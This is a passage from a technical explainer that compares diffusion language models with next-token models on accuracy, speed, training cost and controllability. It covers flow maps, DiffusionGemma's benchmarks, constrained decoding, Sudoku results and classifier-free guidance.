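The gap stayed roughly constant over the budgets tested, but the largest budget was only 10²⁰ operations. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training LLaDA took about 1,000 times as much. In a longer run with models of about 100 million parameters, RePlaid's perplexity on web text was at most 22.1, slightly better than MDLM's 23.1 but much worse than the next-token model's 17.5. At a given training budget, RePlaid's best size had little more than half as many parameters as MDLM's, which reduces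 the compute needed to run it.

LangFlow's claim to rival discrete diffusion is harder to judge. Its perplexity bound on web text is 24.6 or 33.3, depending on whether the calculation accounts for self-conditioning. Its generative perplexity of 36.5 nearly matches a next-token model's 35.9, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that its samples are less varied than those of some discrete models.

### Flow maps: learning where the path ends

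Dieleman thinks continuous diffusion came back mainly because it should be easier to run in very few steps. Discrete diffusion draws the tokens in each pass independently, so it can produce mismatched pairs like "New Angeles". Fewer passes make such mismatches more likely because each pass has to draw more tokens.

In continuous diffusion, all the randomness can come from the starting noise. The later steps can be deterministic, so the same noise always leads to the same text. If "New York" and "Los Angeles" are equally likely, half of the possible starting noise leads to each city. Both positions depend on the same noise, so the model can fill them with words from the same city without further random draws. *Parallel Token Prediction* uses the same idea when it gives the network its random numbers in advance.

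An ordinary denoising network still can't jump from pure noise to text in one step. It predicts the average of all the possibilities, which is half "New" and half "Los" at the first position. A flow map is a network that learns where each path ends instead. Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Map Language Models*, train one by distillation, which means teaching a model to reproduce a slower model's results in fewer steps. The training relies on a consistency rule:

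jump from 1 to 0 = jump from 1 to 0.5, then jump from 0.5 to 0

The same rule holds for any starting, middle and end noise levels. The original network provides the direction of the smallest steps, and the new network learns each longer jump by matching it to two shorter ones.

Masked diffusion has no direct equivalent, because every text starts from the same fully masked draft and a deterministic map from that draft could produce only one text. Lee and colleagues prove a more general version of this limit for discrete states.

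### Few-step samples so far

Lee and colleagues tested their flow map on web text with a 179-million-parameter model. The table compares its generative perplexity with that of discrete models that had also been distilled.

| Passes | Flow map | Masked diffusion | Uniform-state diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 168.3 | 1,298.8 | 370.5 |
| 2 | 133.3 | 758.2 | 210.2 |
| 4 | 111.3 | 239.3 | 154.7 |

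The flow map did best at every step count, and the uniform-state model's one-pass samples were also very repetitive. But the flow map's teacher scored 62.2 with 1,024 passes. A sample from a flow map trained on news sentences includes the phrase "top scientists could be sent on the more year of a decade", where neighbouring words fit together but the whole makes no sense.

Tasks with right answers show the weakness more clearly. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, this kind of flow map solved 0.0% in one pass. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Asynchronous Flow Map Language Models*, improved on it by letting some positions lose their noise earlier than others. In a couplet, for example, the rhyming word can be settled first and the words before it chosen to fit. The flow map then learns to reproduce the result in one pass. This raised accuracy on GSM8K to 11.4%, while the slower model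 scored 36.4% in 32 steps. On hard Sudoku puzzles, the best one-pass model solved 14.4%, compared with 95.6% in 32 steps. A single pass can keep the correlations in theory, but these small networks have not learned to do it reliably.

Gushchin, Baranchuk and Korotin (2026), in *Alpha Diffusion Language Models*, argue that discrete diffusion doesn't need a continuous path to avoid clashes. Independent predictions are consistent if the network puts all its probability on one valid text. Cross-entropy discourages this, so they replace it with

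loss = (1 − Pᵅ) ÷ α

where P is the product of the probabilities given to all the hidden tokens. As α approaches 0, this becomes ordinary cross-entropy. Take the earlier example in which "Harry Potter" has probability 0.4 and "Star Wars" and "Clone Wars" have 0.3 each. With α = 1, the best independent predictions give only "Harry Potter". With α = 0.5, they give "Star Wars" and "Clone Wars" equally often. Neither setting produces "Harry Wars", but both leave out valid answers, which a perfect flow map would keep.

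Their model solved 34.6% of GSM8K in four passes, while none of the earlier continuous or discrete methods they compared exceeded 7.7%. But the asynchronous flow map did better in a single pass. The case for continuous diffusion in few-step generation is therefore weaker than the theory suggests, at least for tasks where one good answer is enough.

Lafa offers the most direct comparison with a strong next-token model. Its 7-billion-parameter flow map generates blocks of four tokens. Average accuracy on instructions, maths and code was 49.0% with one step per block, 63.3% with two, 69.4% with four and 71.0% with eight. The same Qwen model, fine-tuned on the same data for next-token prediction, scored 73.9%. Four steps per block is one pass per token, the same as next-token prediction, so the flow map saves passes only with fewer than four steps, where it loses more accuracy.

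Chavan and colleagues used Lafa for speculative decoding, where it drafts a block of 16 tokens in one continuous step and then checks them with its own next-token predictions. For a single user, Lafa generated text 2.54 times as fast as the fine-tuned Qwen model, with similar accuracy.

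## Diffusion and next-token models compared on speed, quality and training cost

Most comparisons of diffusion with next-token prediction use models that differ in size and training data. The closest to a matched test is Google's comparison of DiffusionGemma, which it released in June 2026, with Gemma 4, the next-token model it made DiffusionGemma from. The version of Gemma 4 that Google used is a mixture-of-experts model with 25.2 billion parameters, 3.8 billion of them active for each token.

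### Converting Gemma 4

Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes two stages of training, which together used less than 10% as many tokens as Gemma 4's training. In the first stage, the network learned uniform-state diffusion in blocks of 256 tokens. It soon gave good short answers, but needed much longer training to write a chain of thought without getting stuck in repetition.

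At that point the model wrote about 5 tokens per pass, and its answers became much worse if it had to write more. The second stage combined reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, with distillation. The model wrote answers slowly, and training taught it to favor those that earned higher rewards and to reach them in fewer passes. Output rose to nearly 20 tokens per pass. The average score on two hard tests, GPQA Diamond (science questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming), rose by 10 points, and answers became about half as long.

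In each pass, the sampler ranks the positions by entropy, from most certain to least. It accepts positions in that order as long as the entropies of those already accepted total no more than 0.1, then fills the rest with new random tokens. If "New York" and "Los Angeles" are equally likely, each of the two positions has an entropy of 0.69, so the sampler accepts only one of the words, and the next pass can choose the other to match. A block is finished when its average entropy is below 0.005 and two passes in a row give the same predictions. This takes about 12 passes on average and at most 48.

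### The loss in accuracy

The table gives scores with chain of thought turned on. DiffusionGemma can still generate one token at a time, so the middle column shows the scores its retrained parameters get without diffusion.

| Test | DiffusionGemma, by diffusion | DiffusionGemma, token by token | Gemma 4 | Loss by diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (contest maths) | 69.1 | 84.2 | 88.3 | 19.2 |
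| Putnam (university contest maths) | 67.4 | 74.7 | 81.0 | 13.6 |
| HiddenMath (Google's own) | 80.6 | 85.4 | 87.2 | 6.6 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 96.3 | 96.6 | 96.7 | 0.4 |
| MGSM (school maths, many languages) | 84.8 | 87.9 | 92.9 | 8.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 73.2 | 79.8 | 82.3 | 9.1 |
| BigBench Extra Hard (reasoning) | 47.6 | 59.1 | 64.8 | 17.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 77.6 | 78.8 | 82.6 | 5.0 |
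| MMMLU (exam questions, many languages) | 81.5 | 82.2 | 86.3 | 4.8 |
| MMMU Pro (questions with images) | 54.3 | 63.3 | 73.8 | 19.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (code) | 69.1 | 71.4 | 77.1 | 8.0 |
| Codeforces (code, Elo rating) | 1429 | 1569 | 1718 | 289 |
| HumanEval (code) | 94.5 | 98.2 | 98.8 | 4.3 |
| BigCodeBench (code) | 46.0 | 47.7 | 50.2 | 4.2 |
| LBPP (code) | 81.0 | 86.3 | 89.5 | 8.5 |
| Natural2Code (Google's own) | 94.0 | 96.2 | 96.3 | 2.3 |
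| IFEval (following instructions) | 97.4 | 97.2 | 98.7 | 1.3 |
| Tau2 Retail (agent tasks) | 71.5 | 75.4 | 85.5 | 14.0 |
| Tau2 Airline (agent tasks) | 69.0 | 72.0 | 76.0 | 7.0 |
| Tau2 Telecom (agent tasks) | 28.1 | 33.8 | 43.0 | 14.9 |

DiffusionGemma scores lower than the next-token model on all 20 tests. The average gap is 8.8 points, excluding the Codeforces rating. Nearly half of that gap remains when DiffusionGemma generates text token by token, so that part comes from the retraining. The rest appears only when it generates text by diffusion, and may be partly due to shorter answers.

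The loss on MMMU Pro is partly due to a defect in this release. When a question includes images, the model sometimes fails to mark the end of its reasoning, and it scores 66.0 with reasoning switched off. Google also attributes the overall gap to the short retraining, the emphasis on speed, and design choices inherited from Gemma 4. The table therefore measures the loss from one conversion, and a diffusion model trained from scratch at this size might lose less.

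Google's launch figures from June are a separate set. NVIDIA's *DiffusionGemma 26B A4B IT* (2026) lists 15 of them. Nine agree with the later technical report, and the other six are:

| Launch test | DiffusionGemma | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 11.0 | 8.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with search | 11.9 | 17.2 |
| MATH-Vision | 70.5 | 82.4 |
| MedXPertQA (medical questions) | 49.0 | 58.1 |
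| MRCR v2 (recall from long texts) | 32.0 | 44.1 |
| OmniDocBench (reading errors, lower is better) | 0.319 | 0.149 |

DiffusionGemma leads on only one test across the two sets, the one in the first line. Its errors in reading documents are more than twice as large as Gemma 4's.

### Speed for a single user

Speed depends on two numbers:

tokens per second = tokens per pass ÷ seconds per pass

DiffusionGemma generates 1,456 tokens a second on one Nvidia H100 data-centre chip, averaging 19.74 tokens per 13.56-millisecond pass. Gemma 4 generates 204 a second on the same chip, or 303 with its multi-token drafter. A DiffusionGemma pass covers 256 positions but keeps the chip busy for only 3.2 times as long as a Gemma 4 pass, because reading the weights takes most of the time in both. The mixture of experts limits the gain, as it does for Gemma 4's drafters, because a block of 256 tokens requires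 reading the weights of about 84 experts in each layer, compared with 8 for a single token.

DiffusionGemma's reported speed was lower at launch. Google's chart, shown in The Decoder's *Google's new open model DiffusionGemma generates text from noise*, gives 1,107 tokens a second against 303. *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* averages 1,479 over seven tests, some easy enough for the model to finish a block in nine or ten passes. The report's speeds on GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench average 1,243, so the choice of tests may explain some of the increase.

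Switching off Gemma 4's chain of thought is another way to get faster answers. The next table compares the options on the seven tests. The times are approximate because each is the average number of tokens divided by the average speed.

| Model | Average score | Average tokens | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, with reasoning | 89.3 | 7,207 | 23.8 |
| Gemma 4, without | 83.9 | 1,816 | 6.0 |
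| DiffusionGemma, with reasoning | 80.8 | 4,001 | 2.7 |
| DiffusionGemma, without | 72.6 | 829 | 0.5 |

With reasoning on in both models, DiffusionGemma answers almost nine times as fast as Gemma 4 but scores 8.5 points lower. Compared with Gemma 4 without reasoning, it is about 2.2 times as fast and scores 3 points lower. DiffusionGemma reaches speeds that Gemma 4 can't, but the almost ninefold figure overstates the speedup a user gets at similar accuracy.

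### Why the advantage shrinks on a busy server

Each DiffusionGemma pass processes 256 positions to produce about 20 tokens, or roughly 13 positions per token, while plain next-token generation processes one position per token. For a single user, the extra arithmetic adds little time because it uses chip capacity that would otherwise be idle.

On a busy server, batching lets Gemma 4 use the spare computing capacity too, and DiffusionGemma falls behind because it needs 13 times as much arithmetic per token. In Google's test, Gemma 4 overtook DiffusionGemma in total output at around 32 simultaneous requests. Google's launch announcement, *DiffusionGemma*, therefore recommends the model for local use and warns that it can cost more to run in a busy cloud service.

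The crossover could move, because Google had not tuned the software for large batches and each request in the test had only 4,096 tokens of input. With longer texts, next-token generation spends more of its time reading each user's KV cache, which DiffusionGemma reads only once every 20 tokens or so. Google has not yet tested this under realistic traffic.

### Mercury 2 and the vendors' speeds

The start-up Inception released Mercury 2, a commercial diffusion model, in February 2026. The model's size is not public. According to *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, Inception puts the model's speed at about 1,000 tokens a second on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis reports a median of about 987.

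Google's estimate of the speed of Mercury 2, a competitor's product, is lower. In July 2026, Google sent Mercury 2 questions through a public service and fitted the total time of each request to a formula with a fixed delay, a time per input token and a time per output token. This gave 600 tokens a second over the seven tests and 489 on GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench. Different hardware and network conditions could account for much of the gap. The figure of 600 is somewhat high because it includes failed answers in which Mercury 2 rapidly repeated itself until it reached the 50,000-token limit.

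In the same tests, Mercury 2 scored higher than Gemma 4 on AIME (91.7 to 88.3) and Codeforces (1986 to 1718), but lower on GPQA Diamond (75.2 to 82.3). A diffusion model can therefore be both fast and good at contest maths and code. People outside Inception don't know Mercury 2's size or how it was trained, so they can't say whether a next-token model built with the same resources would do better.

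### iLLaDA and training from scratch

iLLaDA, the masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, avoids the complications of conversion. Nie and colleagues compared it with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, first as a base model, before any training on instructions, and then as a finished assistant.

| Test | iLLaDA base | Qwen2.5 base | iLLaDA assistant | Qwen2.5 assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 74.8 | 71.9 | 71.6 | 76.6 |
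| GSM8K | 81.9 | 78.9 | 89.0 | 91.6 |
| MATH | 38.4 | 41.1 | 56.7 | 75.5 |
| HumanEval | 50.0 | 56.7 | 65.9 | 84.8 |
| MBPP | 57.8 | 63.6 | 58.0 | 79.2 |
| Average of all tests | 63.9 | 63.3 | 67.1 | 77.1 |

The averages also include tests not shown here, which differ between the two comparisons. The base models are nearly level, although iLLaDA trained on a third fewer tokens. The 0.6-point margin depends partly on a scoring rule that Nie and colleagues designed for multiple-choice questions. The rule reveals the tokens of each candidate answer in the order easiest for the model to predict and sums their log probabilities. By their figures, using the usual likelihood score instead would lower iLLaDA's average by about 0.4 points.

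Nie and colleagues attribute most of the ten-point gap between the assistants to reinforcement learning, which Qwen2.5 received and iLLaDA did not. This is plausible because such training tends to help most with maths and code. But iLLaDA's base model was already behind on MATH, HumanEval and MBPP, so reinforcement learning may not close the whole gap. Nie and colleagues also concede that the comparison is not fully matched.

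*LLaDA MoE v2* (2026) describes a diffusion model trained from scratch, with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. It was trained on 23.5 trillion tokens, 65% as many as Qwen3, a next-token model of the same size. It scored 16 points higher on HumanEval than SDAR Sci, a diffusion model of the same size that was converted from a next-token model, so conversion doesn't always lead to higher scores than training from scratch.

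However, token counts don't fully measure training cost. In the controlled comparison by Yang and colleagues, masked diffusion needed 14 times as much compute as next-token training to reach the same loss. iLLaDA's results don't contradict this finding, because benchmark scores also depend on which training texts the developers chose, and Qwen2.5 is almost two years older than iLLaDA.

### Five models under one protocol

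Developers usually choose their own tests and settings, but Bertolani, Bucciarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Language Models*, ran five large diffusion models on eight benchmarks with the same software. They also compared four small ones on perplexity. The table compares Qwen3-8B with the best of the four diffusion models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

| Test | Qwen3-8B | Best diffusion model |
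|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.4 | 83.4 (Fast-dLLM) |
| HumanEval | 63.4 | 69.5 (Fast-dLLM) |
| MBPP | 64.8 | 57.0 (Dream) |
| MMLU | 74.8 | 71.7 (Dream) |
| MMLU-Redux | 78.4 | 76.0 (Dream) |
| HellaSwag (completing everyday scenes) | 75.0 | 73.8 (Dream) |
| English–German translation (chrF score) | 58.2 | 54.9 (LLaDA 1.5) |
| Sudoku | 8.0 | 75.0 (Dream) |

Qwen3 leads on six of the eight benchmarks, even though the comparison favours diffusion by using the best result from four diffusion models, each in its best setting. Diffusion clearly leads only on Sudoku. Its lead on HumanEval is doubtful because the smaller Qwen3-4B scored 72.0, higher than Fast-dLLM.

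The designs differ more in computation than in accuracy. To answer GSM8K questions, Dream used about 1,200 times as much computation as Qwen3-8B. That corresponds to about 1,020 passes over the whole draft, each recomputing everything. Fast-dLLM, which writes in blocks, used only 1.7 times as much as Qwen3-8B. A model that revises a whole text at one token per pass loses the speed advantage that motivates diffusion.

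### How many passes a text needs

Using fewer passes saves time but means drawing more tokens independently. Li and Cai (2025), in *A Convergence Theory for Diffusion Language Models*, worked out the cost for masked diffusion that fills positions in a random order. They measure the error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average difference in log-probability between the true distribution of texts and the model's. With T passes of roughly equal size, it is at most

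(constant ÷ T) × (sum over tokens of how much the other tokens reveal about each one) + training error

The quantity in the second bracket is called mutual information, and it is zero if the tokens are unrelated and large if each one strongly constrains the others. Doubling the number of passes halves this part of the error. Li and Cai also prove a lower bound of the same form, so in general one can't do much better.

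Feng, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Benefit and Limitation of Diffusion Language Model*, show that whether this error matters depends on the task. Suppose a text consists of 100 city names, each either "New York" or "Los Angeles" with equal probability, and count each word as one token. A name comes out wrong half the time if both its words are drawn in the same pass, and is always right otherwise. If the program fills the 200 positions in random order, the results are approximately:

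| Passes | Wrong names, out of 100 | Chance that the whole text is right |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.8 | 0.8% |
| 50 | 0.75 | 47% |
| 100 | 0.25 | 78% |
| 200 | 0 | 100% |

A diffusion model gets 95% of the names in a text right with ten passes. That share is the same for a text with 200 names, but the chance that the whole text is correct falls to about 0.004%. The quality of the average token depends only on the number of passes, so longer texts need more passes to be entirely correct.

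Feng and colleagues prove that for simple artificial languages in which each token depends only on a fixed number of earlier ones, the number of passes a diffusion model needs for near-optimal perplexity does not increase with text length. But they also construct a language with 16 symbols and prove that more than half of the texts the model generates in it contain an error unless the number of passes grows in proportion to length.

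Their experiments show the same split between perplexity and accuracy. MDLM, the small masked diffusion model, needed only 32 passes to write 1,024-token texts that matched GPT-2 Medium's on perplexity, and it was 2.28 times as fast. But on GSM8K maths problems, the accuracy of a 1.1-billion-parameter diffusion model dropped sharply as soon as it had fewer passes than the answer had tokens. Bertolani and colleagues found much the same with LLaDA. Its code scores rose almost in a straight line up to one pass per token, though its maths scores improved less after one pass for every four tokens.

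DiffusionGemma seems to be an exception, since it scores 96.3 on GSM8K with about nine passes per block. This may be because its second stage of training, which used reinforcement learning and distillation, lowered its entropy. Mutual information can't exceed entropy, so a model that is nearly certain of every token has few dependencies between tokens left to break. Before that stage, the model kept improving up to 192 passes per block. The lower entropy probably also makes its answers less varied, and its largest losses still include contest maths, where one wrong step spoils the result.

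Both proofs assume that the sampler picks positions at random. In the example, a sampler that filled in the first word of every name and then the second would need only two passes. A sampler can therefore beat the bounds by choosing a good order, if it can tell which positions depend on each other.

### Learning from repeated data

Developers are using up good new text, so a method that gained more from training on the same text repeatedly would be valuable. Nie and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, by Prabhudesai and colleagues and by Ni and colleagues, as evidence that diffusion models overtake next-token models when training repeats limited data many times. In one of Ni and colleagues' experiments, a diffusion model was still improving after 96 passes over the same billion tokens.

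A plausible reason is that a diffusion model's training task changes each time it sees the same text. A new random mask hides different words, which the model has to recover from the words left visible, whereas a next-token model always predicts the same token from the same preceding text.

iLLaDA's fine-tuning fits this pattern. Its results on maths and exam questions generally improved over 12 rounds of training on the same 25 billion tokens of instructions. But Nie and colleagues did not train a next-token model for as many rounds, so the experiment can't show that diffusion benefits more.

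There are two reasons to be cautious about the wider claim. Each extra pass over the data takes compute, and diffusion already needs more compute than next-token training to reach a given loss on new text, so the advantage matters only to developers who run out of data before compute. The benefit may also come from varied prediction tasks rather than from diffusion itself. Next-token training can vary its tasks too, for example by hiding some of the input tokens, as Frydenlund did on the path-star task, or by adding reversed copies of each text, as Golovneva and colleagues did. A fair test would include such variations when training the next-token model.

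### Scores that mislead

Many papers on diffusion judge samples by generative perplexity, which works for any kind of generator but rewards the wrong things.

Generative perplexity, where lower is better, gives better scores to less varied text, even when it isn't obviously repetitive like "love love love". Suppose "Harry Potter" has probability 0.4 and two other phrases have 0.3 each. When a perfect model does the scoring, a generator that matches these probabilities scores 2.97 per phrase, while one that writes only "Harry Potter" scores 2.5. Lowering the sampling temperature can therefore improve the score without improving the model.

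Perplexity also barely changes when a text contains a fatal mistake. Suppose a 1,000-token solution has one wrong digit, and the judging model gives that digit a probability of 0.001, compared with 0.5 for the right one. The solution's perplexity rises by only 0.6%. This is why Feng and colleagues could find diffusion efficient when measured by perplexity but inefficient when measured by sequence error rate, the share of texts that contain any error. They propose reporting both. For open-ended writing, where no single answer is right, the alternative is MAUVE, which Wang and colleagues chose.

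Perplexity on a fixed human text doesn't depend on how varied a model's own output is, but the ranking of models still depends on which text is used. Arriola and colleagues found that block diffusion did better than ordinary masked diffusion on web text. Bertolani and colleagues found the reverse on 1,000 samples from their benchmarks, where block diffusion had a perplexity of 36.2, masked diffusion 28.5 and GPT-2 21.0 (lower is better).

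Accuracy on tasks is easier to interpret, though settings can distort it too. In Google's tests, LLaDA 2.1 Flash, a diffusion model with 100 billion parameters, solved 80% of the AIME contest problems but only 45% of the easier school problems in GSM8K. The low GSM8K score is probably due to a fault in the settings or in how the software read the answers, rather than a real weakness at arithmetic. Fast-dLLM scored 30.8% on HellaSwag, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Bertolani and colleagues scored it by hiding all of each candidate ending and predicting its tokens at once, which ignores how the tokens depend on one another. This method can't fully explain the low score, because another model, SDLM, scored 69.7% with it.

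Bertolani and colleagues argue for a common protocol that fixes the tasks and reports the number of passes, because a diffusion model's accuracy and speed both depend on that number. For a user, answer length and server load matter just as much. DiffusionGemma's lead in tokens per second would be different in a test with 64 simultaneous users, or in one that compared models at equal accuracy.

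## Controlling the output: filling gaps, meeting constraints and training on rewards

Supporters of diffusion also argue that it gives people more control over what a model writes. Control here means making the output meet a given condition. The output may have to fit the text around it, obey a rule, have a quality such as a cheerful tone, or earn a high reward based on human judgements or automatic checks. Diffusion has an advantage at filling gaps, but next-token models are easier to constrain to a grammar and to train on rewards.

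### Filling a gap

A masked diffusion model needs no special training to fill a gap, because it has already learned to predict masked tokens at random positions in a text. The program keeps the known text on both sides, puts masks in the gap and runs the usual generation procedure.

A plain next-token model can't use the text after a gap to fill it, because each position attends only to earlier ones. Developers solve this with fill-in-the-middle training, which moves the middle of a document to the end. For example, "The cat slept on the sofa" might be reordered as "The cat", "on the sofa", "slept", with markers between the pieces, so that the model learns to predict "slept" from the text on both sides. The model still predicts one token at a time. Code-completion tools use this method widely.

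Filling several gaps at once is much harder than filling one. In *Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars*, Mündler, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) removed random spans from C++ programs and asked next-token models to fill the gaps. The largest model, with 33 billion parameters, produced working code 69.8% of the time with one gap, 29.8% with two and 12.6% with three. If it had an independent 69.8% chance of filling each gap correctly, it would have succeeded 49% of the time with two gaps and 34% with three. The paper did not test diffusion models on the same task, so the results don't show whether they would do better.

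When a diffusion model fills a gap, the number of masks fixes the length of the new text in advance, and the right length is usually unknown. Generating text in blocks also limits how much of the text after the gap the model can use. DiffusionGemma can use later text only if it is in the current 256-token block or in the prompt.

### Keeping to a grammar

Software that reads a model's output often needs an exact format, such as JSON, a standard notation for structured data. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) describes the usual method for next-token models. A parser tracks the text so far, and the program gives zero probability to every token that the format does not allow next. Any text the model completes this way is valid. The check used to slow generation, but *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) reports a method up to 700 times faster than earlier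 ones on programming languages, which brings generation close to its unconstrained speed.

*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) shows that masking can distort the relative probabilities of valid outputs. Suppose a form accepts only "New York" and "Los Angeles". The model gives "New" a probability of 0.6 and "Los" 0.4. "Los" is always followed by "Angeles", but "New" is usually followed by "Orleans" and only 10% of the time by "York". Masking allows both first words and then forces "York" after "New", so it produces "New York" 60% of the time. Without masking, "New York" would make up only 0.06 ÷ 0.46, or 13%, of the valid outputs.

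A further problem with diffusion is that the model fills several positions at once, so checking each one separately doesn't guarantee a valid combination. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) gives the example of a two-character number. Both "1." and ".1" are valid, so a full stop is allowed in either position, but drawing the two characters independently can produce "..", which is invalid.

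Mündler and colleagues instead check each proposed token against the whole draft. Their program rejects the token if no text could fill the remaining gaps and satisfy the grammar. To keep this check manageable, it assumes that a gap can hold any number of tokens. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead-Then-Verify*, point out that the program can therefore accept a token that leaves too little room to complete the draft. In C, for example, the brackets after `for` need two semicolons, but the program may accept a closing bracket that leaves only one free position for them.

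Zhang and colleagues use the model's predictions to avoid this. When the model proposes a token, their program fills the earlier gaps in ten ways and uses a parser to check whether any result could continue into valid code. For drafts known to be completable, at least one of the ten fillings was valid about 98% of the time. The table shows their results for LLaDA on C++ problems, with one answer per problem.

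| Method | Valid code, % | Passes the tests, % |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 74.2 | 16.3 |
| Forced left to right, with a grammar mask | 66.3 | 15.7 |
| Mündler and colleagues | 86.1 | 17.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 90.9 | 19.5 |

Forcing the diffusion model to write from left to right made it worse than having no constraint. In one example from another model, it repeated the same `if` statement until it ran out of room. The right-hand column also shows how little a grammar can do for correctness. Mündler and colleagues saw this even more clearly when their program finished failed drafts with arbitrary valid code. Valid C++ from LLaDA rose from 13.3% to 99.7%, while working C++ rose from 3.8% to 5.3%. (Their lower starting point probably reflects the use of 32 passes for 256 tokens, compared with 128 for Zhang and colleagues.)

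Dang and Ermon have an exact method for simpler rules that a finite automaton can express. An automaton is a set of states with rules for which token leads from one state to another. The program works backwards from the end of the text, adding up the probability of every valid way to finish from each state. It can then draw a complete valid draft in each pass, and the valid drafts keep the relative probabilities that the independent predictions gave them. Going through the positions one by one more than doubled the running time, but a version that repeatedly splits the text in half and handles the halves in parallel added only 4%. The method can handle a fixed format for function calls, but not unlimited nesting, such as brackets within brackets.

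| Function calls in Python format, % correct | Simpler set | Set from real users |
|---|---|---|
| Dream, unconstrained | 36.3 | 22.4 |
| Dream, constrained | 78.3 | 69.7 |
| LLaDA, unconstrained | 71.4 | 50.3 |
| LLaDA, constrained | 83.8 | 64.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (next-token) | 84.0 | 70.8 |
| Qwen3-8B (next-token) | 88.6 | 80.1 |

With the constraint, the diffusion models come close to Llama's scores but not to Qwen3's. The next-token scores come from a public leaderboard, and a grammar mask might raise them as well. Constrained diffusion has therefore become practical, but next-token models can already meet such constraints with little computation.

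### Sudoku and the order of filling

Sudoku is the usual example of a task that suits diffusion, because each digit depends on others across the grid and the easiest cell to fill next is rarely the next one from left to right.

Kim, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best*, trained a masked diffusion model with 6 million parameters to solve Sudoku puzzles. They compared three ways of choosing the next cell to fill: at random, by the highest probability for any digit, and by the margin between the two most probable digits. A cell with a probability of 0.50 for a 4 and 0.48 for a 7 has a high top probability but a margin of only 0.02. The study also used two next-token models with 42 million parameters, one of which was also trained on examples showing a good solving order. The harder puzzles required trial and error or strategies absent from the training data.

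| Model and order | Puzzles solved, % | Harder puzzles solved, % |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token, no order given | 9.7 | – |
| Next-token, taught a solving order | 87.2 | 32.6 |
| Diffusion, random order | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| Diffusion, highest probability | 18.5 | 9.4 |
| Diffusion, largest margin | 89.5 | 49.9 |

Diffusion training alone didn't help. When the diffusion model filled in each puzzle in a random order, it did worse than the plain next-token model. Nearly all of the gain came from choosing the order well, which the diffusion model could do without being trained on a solving order. Teaching the next-token model a solving order closed most of the gap on ordinary puzzles, but not on harder ones.

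The size of these effects depends heavily on the puzzles and the model. Kim and colleagues note that an earlier study reported solving 100% of puzzles with a diffusion model of the same size and the highest-probability rule, presumably on easier puzzles. In *Scheduling Thoughts*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a 1-billion-parameter model and a different collection of puzzles. Random order solved 62.7%, the highest-probability rule 82.0% and the largest-margin rule 80.0%, so the margin rule's large advantage disappeared.

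They then trained a small additional network to choose the next cell, rewarding it when the diffusion model gave the correct digit a high probability. This raised the score to 91.8%. An order based on human solving logic reached only 76.6%. After they trained the diffusion model further on each order, the human order scored 97.8% and the learned one 97.5%, which suggests that how well an order works depends partly on whether the model has been trained on it.

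For ordinary prose, the best order may be left to right. Kim and colleagues scored a text diffusion model along different orders and found a loss of 3.17 from left to right and 3.25 in random order, even though the model's training had favoured neither.

Google's *DiffusionGemma the developer guide* reports that fine-tuning on Sudoku puzzles raised DiffusionGemma's success rate from almost zero to 80%. In the example shown, the original model had not solved the puzzle after 48 passes, while the fine-tuned one solved it in 12. Google explains that next-token models struggle with Sudoku because they can't look at later cells or backtrack. That is true of a model that writes only the finished grid. But a next-token model can see all the clues in the prompt, and it can use a chain of thought to try a digit and withdraw it.

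The guide gives no result for Gemma 4 fine-tuned on the same puzzles, so the jump to 80% shows that DiffusionGemma can learn Sudoku but not that diffusion is needed. A fair baseline would be a next-token model trained on the same puzzles and allowed to write a chain of thought, or at least to choose its own order by naming each cell before filling it. The comparison should also count the computation each model uses. *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles* (2024) suggests that such a baseline would be strong. Its next-token model, trained on the order in which a solver filled the cells, did about as well as a neural network designed for Sudoku.

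Differences in formatting can also be mistaken for differences in reasoning. In tests by Dang and Ermon, Dream solved 36.4% of 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles, but only 38.0% of its answers had the right format and kept the given digits. Enforcing those two conditions, without enforcing any Sudoku rules, raised its score to 92.4%. Dream's lead of 75% to 8% over Qwen3-8B in the comparison by Bertolani and colleagues should be checked for the same problem before anyone attributes it to better reasoning.

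### Guidance: steering by degrees

A cheerful tone or a simple style is a matter of degree, so no parser can enforce it. Guidance steers a model towards such a quality while it writes. It starts from Bayes' rule, by which the probability of a text given a condition is proportional to

P(text) × P(condition | text)

In classifier guidance, the language model supplies the first factor and a separate classifier the second. Continuous diffusion combines them at each step by moving its vectors in the direction

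∇ log p(x) + w × ∇ log p(c | x)

Here x stands for the noisy vectors, c for the condition and w for the strength of the steering. The symbol ∇ gives the direction in which a quantity rises fastest. The classifier has to be trained on noisy vectors because it will classify them.

Classifier-free guidance needs no second network. During training, the developers leave out the condition for a random share of the examples, so the model learns to write with and without it. At each step the program then computes

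prediction without c + w × (prediction with c − prediction without c)

With w = 1, the formula gives the ordinary prediction under the condition, and larger values exaggerate the condition's effect. Suppose a review could continue with "good" or "bad", each with probability 0.5, and a request for praise changes these probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2. Applying the formula to log-probabilities with w = 2 raises the probability of "good" to 0.94. The method requires a second prediction at every step, and high values of w reduce variety.

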